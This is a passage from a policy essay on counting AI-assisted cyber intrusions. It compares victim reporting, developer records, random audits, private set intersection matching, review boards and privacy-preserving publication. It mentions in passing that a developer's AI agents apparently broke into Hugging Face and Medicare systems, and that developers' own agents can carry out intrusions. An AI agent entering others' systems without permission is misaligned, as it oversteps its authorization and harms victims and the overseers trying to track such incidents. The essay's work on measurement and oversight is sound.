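| Share of those that victims recognized | 24 / 60 = 40% | 48 / 120 = 40% |
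| Estimated AI-assisted intrusions | 60 / 0.20 = 300 | 120 / 0.40 = 300 |

The estimate is the same in both years, so the agency can tell that the law caused the rise. But sampling error alone gives the first-year estimate a range of about 200 to 440, and an apparent rise of less than about 60% between the two years could be due to chance. The audits would also be expensive, because if one organization in 20 has an intrusion each year, inspectors have to visit 4,000 organizations to find 200 that had one.

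Inspectors will also miss some intrusions, probably the same quiet ones that victims miss. If they found only half of the 160 unreported intrusions in their sample, they would count 40 reports among 120 intrusions and put the reporting rate at 33%. The estimate of AI-assisted intrusions would then be 180 instead of 300.

The calculation also assumes that victims report AI-assisted intrusions as often as other intrusions. Only about 20 of the 200 intrusions in the audits would be AI-assisted, which is too few to test this assumption. Calculating separate reporting rates for large and small organizations would make the count depend less on it.

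Companies would probably resist letting inspectors search their networks. The agency could promise to use what it finds only for statistics, as census offices do, but if audits were voluntary, the companies with the most to hide would still be the most likely to refuse. Abraham and colleagues suggest the cheaper check of comparing public data with companies' internal incident records, settled insurance claims and existing audit results, though none of those sources is a random sample of victims.

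### Deciding what to count

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists some basic unsettled questions, including when an incident begins and ends and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. The September 2026 campaign, for example, could count as one attack or about 100. If an agency gives each intrusion its own number and a second number shared by all intrusions in the same campaign, researchers can count either intrusions or campaigns.

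Definitions will still have to change as the technology does. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on the AI methods in use before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other". When an agency changes its categories, it can classify one year's cases under both the old and new ones, so researchers can see how much of any change in the counts comes from the relabeling.

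Arnold and Llerena would have developers report events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security. Harm would not be the main trigger, and the requirement would cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI would then have had to report both the Hugging Face and the Medicare breaches without anyone first proving deception or catastrophic risk. They argue that a law shouldn't require companies to establish such facts before reporting, because reports are meant to uncover them.

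Reporting surprising events is a good way to learn about new risks, but a bad way to measure trends. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100 intrusions every year, and the developer finds 80 of them surprising in the first year but only 20 in the third. Its reports fall by three quarters even though the number of intrusions hasn't changed. Arnold and Llerena expect some events to become less important to report once people understand them, and want regulators to have the power to adjust which events are covered. Developers also have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as surprising.

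A law could serve both purposes by requiring developers to send detailed reports on surprising events and a periodic tally of every case in which their models entered someone else's system without permission. The tally would need only a few facts per case, so it would add little work. Arnold and Llerena accept that a wider reporting duty is easier to justify when each report requires little.

### What to ask and when

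A yes-or-no question about AI forces many victims to guess. Offering several levels of confidence would give researchers more information. Suppose that among 600 reports, victims call AI use confirmed or probable in 24 and possible in 60, find no sign of it in 216, and never look for it in 300. Researchers could then say that AI use was confirmed or probable in 8% of the cases victims examined for it and at least possible in 28%, and that half of all cases were never examined.

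Victims may differ on what counts as "probable" and what counts as "possible", and cautious lawyers may always choose "not examined". Tying each answer to a kind of evidence would help make victims' answers consistent. "Confirmed", for example, could require records from the attacker's server or from an AI developer, and "probable" could require at least two independent signs in the logs. Only re-examining the intrusions would show how often victims chose "not examined" to avoid an awkward answer.

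Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a reporting template in which people similarly mark dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. Other parts would need to change before the template could work for intrusions. It appears to require the AI model's name and version, with no "unknown" option, but the victim of an outside attacker will rarely know either. Its list of harms includes privacy violations and financial harm but has no entry for unauthorized access.

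The template also links a first report, any follow-ups and a final report through a shared number. This lets an agency issue early warnings while it waits for a better account of how the attack worked. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face was wrong, and a final report would have replaced it.

But many victims may never submit a final report. If those with the best investigators are the most likely to submit one, the final reports will overstate how well victims in general recognize AI. The agency would have to follow up on a random sample of the unfinished reports and publish the share of all reports that were completed.

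Deadlines should depend on what the agency wants to learn, as Healey argues. Abraham and colleagues propose deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe AI incidents to 15 days for the mildest, because their method for spotting new trends needs recent data. Even 15 days would often be too short to establish whether AI was involved.

The evidence also has to be kept until investigators can examine it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires logs from certain AI systems to be kept for at least six months, which may not be long enough to recognize a slow-building attack. Ordinary victims' network logs can be lost sooner, so the first notice should require the victim to preserve them.

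### Matching victims' reports with developers' records

An agency that compared victims' reports with developers' records could measure the reporting and recognition rates without inspecting anyone. Suppose a developer's records show 50 intrusions that clearly succeeded. The agency finds reports from 10 of the 50 victims, and 4 of those reports mention AI. For intrusions that used that developer's models, the reporting rate is about 20%, and victims recognized AI in about 40% of the cases they reported.

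The developer and the agency could match cases by the victim's web addresses, the dates and the addresses of the attacker's servers. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would let them do this without sharing their full lists, because it reveals only the entries that the lists have in common. Some cases would still be hard to match, since a developer may know only that an attacker targeted a certain cloud server, and not whose it was. If the agency failed to match such a case, it would wrongly count the intrusion as unreported.

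Victims are also more likely to report an intrusion, and to mention AI, if a developer has warned them. The agency should therefore measure the two rates using only what victims reported before any warning. Withholding warnings to get cleaner data would be wrong.

The main objection is confidentiality. Attackers' requests can contain stolen personal data, and a combined file on victims and their weaknesses would be worth stealing. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone might attack a company just to force its secrets into an incident report. These risks would be smaller if the owner of the evidence kept the full copy and sent the agency only what it needs for matching.

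Matching could also discourage developers from looking for misuse. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company has a reason to do fewer risk assessments if it has to report only what they find and no law sets how thorough they must be. A duty to submit every intrusion a developer notices would therefore need minimum standards for monitoring. Practice now varies widely. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI companies and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents.

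### Duties on insurers and hired investigators

In the United States, both doctors and laboratories have to report certain infectious diseases, so a case can reach the health authorities even if the doctor forgets to report it. Insurers and incident-response firms could similarly report intrusions. They see many victims, including small ones that rarely report, and a response firm can apply the same test for AI use to every case it handles. CIRCIA lets a victim have its insurer or response firm file a report for it, but doesn't require those companies to report the intrusions they see.

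Requiring investigators to notify the government of intrusions could discourage victims from seeking the best available help. A company might hire investigators later or not at all, and its lawyers would have another reason to forbid a written report. Insurers might also learn less if customers began to pay for small incidents themselves.

These problems would be smaller if firms reported cases without names and the agency could use the reports only for statistics. But without names, the agency might count the same intrusion three times, once each from the victim, the insurer and the investigators. Victims who had opened a case could prevent most of this by giving the case number to everyone they hired. For other victims, the agency would need a coded version of the company's name that only the matching software could compare. It would still miss any of these victims that had no insurance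 and no investigators.

### A review board that can demand evidence

Egan and Nie want an AI Security Review Board to investigate how AI contributed to particular attacks. It would have full-time members from government, the technology industry and civil society, its own budget, the power to subpoena evidence, and a mission to publish its findings. With a subpoena, it could obtain both the victim's logs and the developer's records.

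One model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 with members from federal agencies and private companies. In about three years it produced three reports, on a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, a group of extortionists known as Lapsus$, and the 2023 theft of American officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud service. The Microsoft case shows what a careful investigation can add. In September 2023, Microsoft explained how the attackers had probably stolen a crucial digital key. In March 2024, as the board was finishing its report, the company admitted that it had found no evidence for an important part of that explanation.

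Egan and Nie acknowledge that the old board had few resources, part-time members and no subpoena power. It was also easy to close, because a presidential order, not an act of Congress, had created it. The Trump administration ended it in early 2025 as part of an effort aimed at "eliminating the misuse of resources".

A Senate bill would fix some of these weaknesses. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Democratic senator Ed Markey's proposal for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board would examine hacks by AI agents that affected federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. It could subpoena witnesses and would not assign legal fault. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. Markey argues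 that the public currently depends on companies "with little incentive to disclose their failures". Developers do invite outside evaluators, but Johnson notes that the developers control the scope, terms and timing of the evaluations.

A subpoena can't recover logs that nobody kept or reach an attacker's own computer in another country. It may also make companies and their lawyers more guarded, even if the board assigns no fault. The board's main investigations can't supply a rate either, because it takes only a few cases and picks them for their importance.

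Such a board could still make counts more reliable if, besides investigating major attacks, its staff re-examined a random sample of a few hundred ordinary reports each year and applied the same test for AI to each. This would provide the recognition rate, and the investigations of major attacks would teach the staff what to look for. The board would need many more people than the old one had.

### Publishing data without exposing victims

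Besides an annual total, researchers need to know how many cases fall into each category, when the intrusions happened and when victims reported them, how many answers were "unknown", which definitions applied, and what the audits found. But these details can identify victims. If an agency divided 24 AI-assisted cases among 16 industries and three company sizes, there would be 48 categories, most with one case or none. If the table listed a single large water utility, readers could often guess which company it was.

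Pustozerova and colleagues suggest avoiding written descriptions and using categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. An agency might publish one table by industry and another by company size, and hide any category with fewer than ten cases. But the researchers also warn that someone could file false reports to learn about a competitor. A person who filed nine in one category would know that a real victim had reported as soon as the agency published a total for it. Adding small random errors to the totals makes this harder, but it also makes small counts less accurate, and most counts of AI-assisted intrusions would be small for now.

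A better compromise may be for the agency to publish broad tables and let approved researchers study the full records in a secure facility. Statistical offices already do this with tax and health records. Outsiders could then check the agency's work without the victims' names becoming public.

### Three systems compared

A government could rely on victims' reports, on developers' reports, or on both, with matching and random audits. The last row of the table uses the same 300 AI-assisted intrusions and is based on the assumption that attackers used commercial models monitored by their developers in 120 of them, and open-weight models on their own hardware in the other 180. In this example, developers notice 60 of the 120, and in 20 of those 60 they can tell that the attacker succeeded.

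| | Victims only | Developers only | Both, with matching and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | Unknown | Unknown | Audits estimate it for intrusions that leave traces |
| Recognition | Unknown | Developers can see that AI was used, but not how much misuse they miss | Matching and re-examination estimate it |
| Stable definitions | Possible if one agency sets them | Unlikely while each company counts differently | Possible with shared case numbers |
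| Usable publication | Possible, with limits on detail | Each company decides, unless a law sets the terms | Possible, but a leak would do the most damage |
| Intrusions by developers' own agents | Included if the victim notices, often without a known source | Included if the developer notices and reports them | Included if either side notices and reports them |
| Attacks with open-weight models on private hardware | Included if the victim recognizes AI | Missing | Included, but only the victim's evidence shows AI use |
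| Documented cases out of 300 (illustrative) | 24 | 20 | About 47 |

The 47 come from three groups. Victims reported 12 of the 60 attacks that developers noticed, and matching identifies all 12 as AI-assisted. Developers know of another 16 successful attacks that victims didn't report. Victims also reported 48 of the remaining 240 intrusions and recognized AI in about 19 of those.

Linking the two sources roughly doubles the number of documented cases but still misses more than 250. The linked system's greatest advantage is its audits, which let researchers estimate how many cases are missing. An agency with a small budget would learn more about trends from victims' reports and a good audit than from an elaborate matching system without an audit.

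Attacks with open-weight models remain the largest gap under all three. A count that relied on developers' records could be badly misleading. If better monitoring drove half of the attackers from commercial models to open ones, the developers' count would halve and the monitoring would appear to have reduced attacks, even if the total number stayed the same.

The linked system does better, but investigators can check their conclusions about attacks that use open-weight models only against what the attackers left behind. If the recognition rate for commercial models came from matching, applying it to open-weight models would mean assuming that the two kinds of attack look alike to victims. That assumption could be wrong if an attacker modifies an open model to work slowly and quietly. Seized servers, decoys and staged attacks with open models would provide some independent evidence.

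Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, because the largest ones need expensive hardware. A host can keep records much as a developer can, so a reporting duty could cover anyone who runs a powerful model for customers. The duty would be harder to apply to hosts in countries that don't cooperate. Companies that only rent out computers usually can't see what their customers' models are doing, and customers would object to such monitoring.

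### What governments have adopted so far

Several governments have adopted parts of such a system. California's rules for self-driving cars combine mandatory incident reports with a denominator, though for collisions, not intrusions. The EU's cybersecurity rules already require reports in stages. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for AI incidents first asks only what went wrong and the probable cause, leaving the root cause for the final report. Australia has a no-fault review board. Starting in 2027, California will publish anonymized totals of critical safety incidents, but its narrow definition may leave few incidents to count.

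Cooperation between countries is at an earlier stage. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement to protect it. Such sharing could help with attacks on victims in several countries, because each government would otherwise see only part of the attack. They also criticize some American state laws for restricting what officials can share about companies' internal use of AI, since those officials may be unable to act on the information themselves.

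No government appears to run random audits to measure how many intrusions go unreported, or to match victims' reports systematically with AI developers' records. Governments would probably need new legal powers to do either. CISA could add a question about AI to its form much more easily. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that the agency uses reports to identify emerging campaigns and warn potential targets. An agency can do this without knowing what share of intrusions are reported, which may be one reason nobody has made measuring that share a priority.

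Congress had several proposals before it in early December 2026, but none had become law. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) describes a bipartisan House bill that would make top AI companies report incidents and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down or slow dangerous models. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties proposed their own review board in November, two months after Markey's bill. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in early December, House Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.
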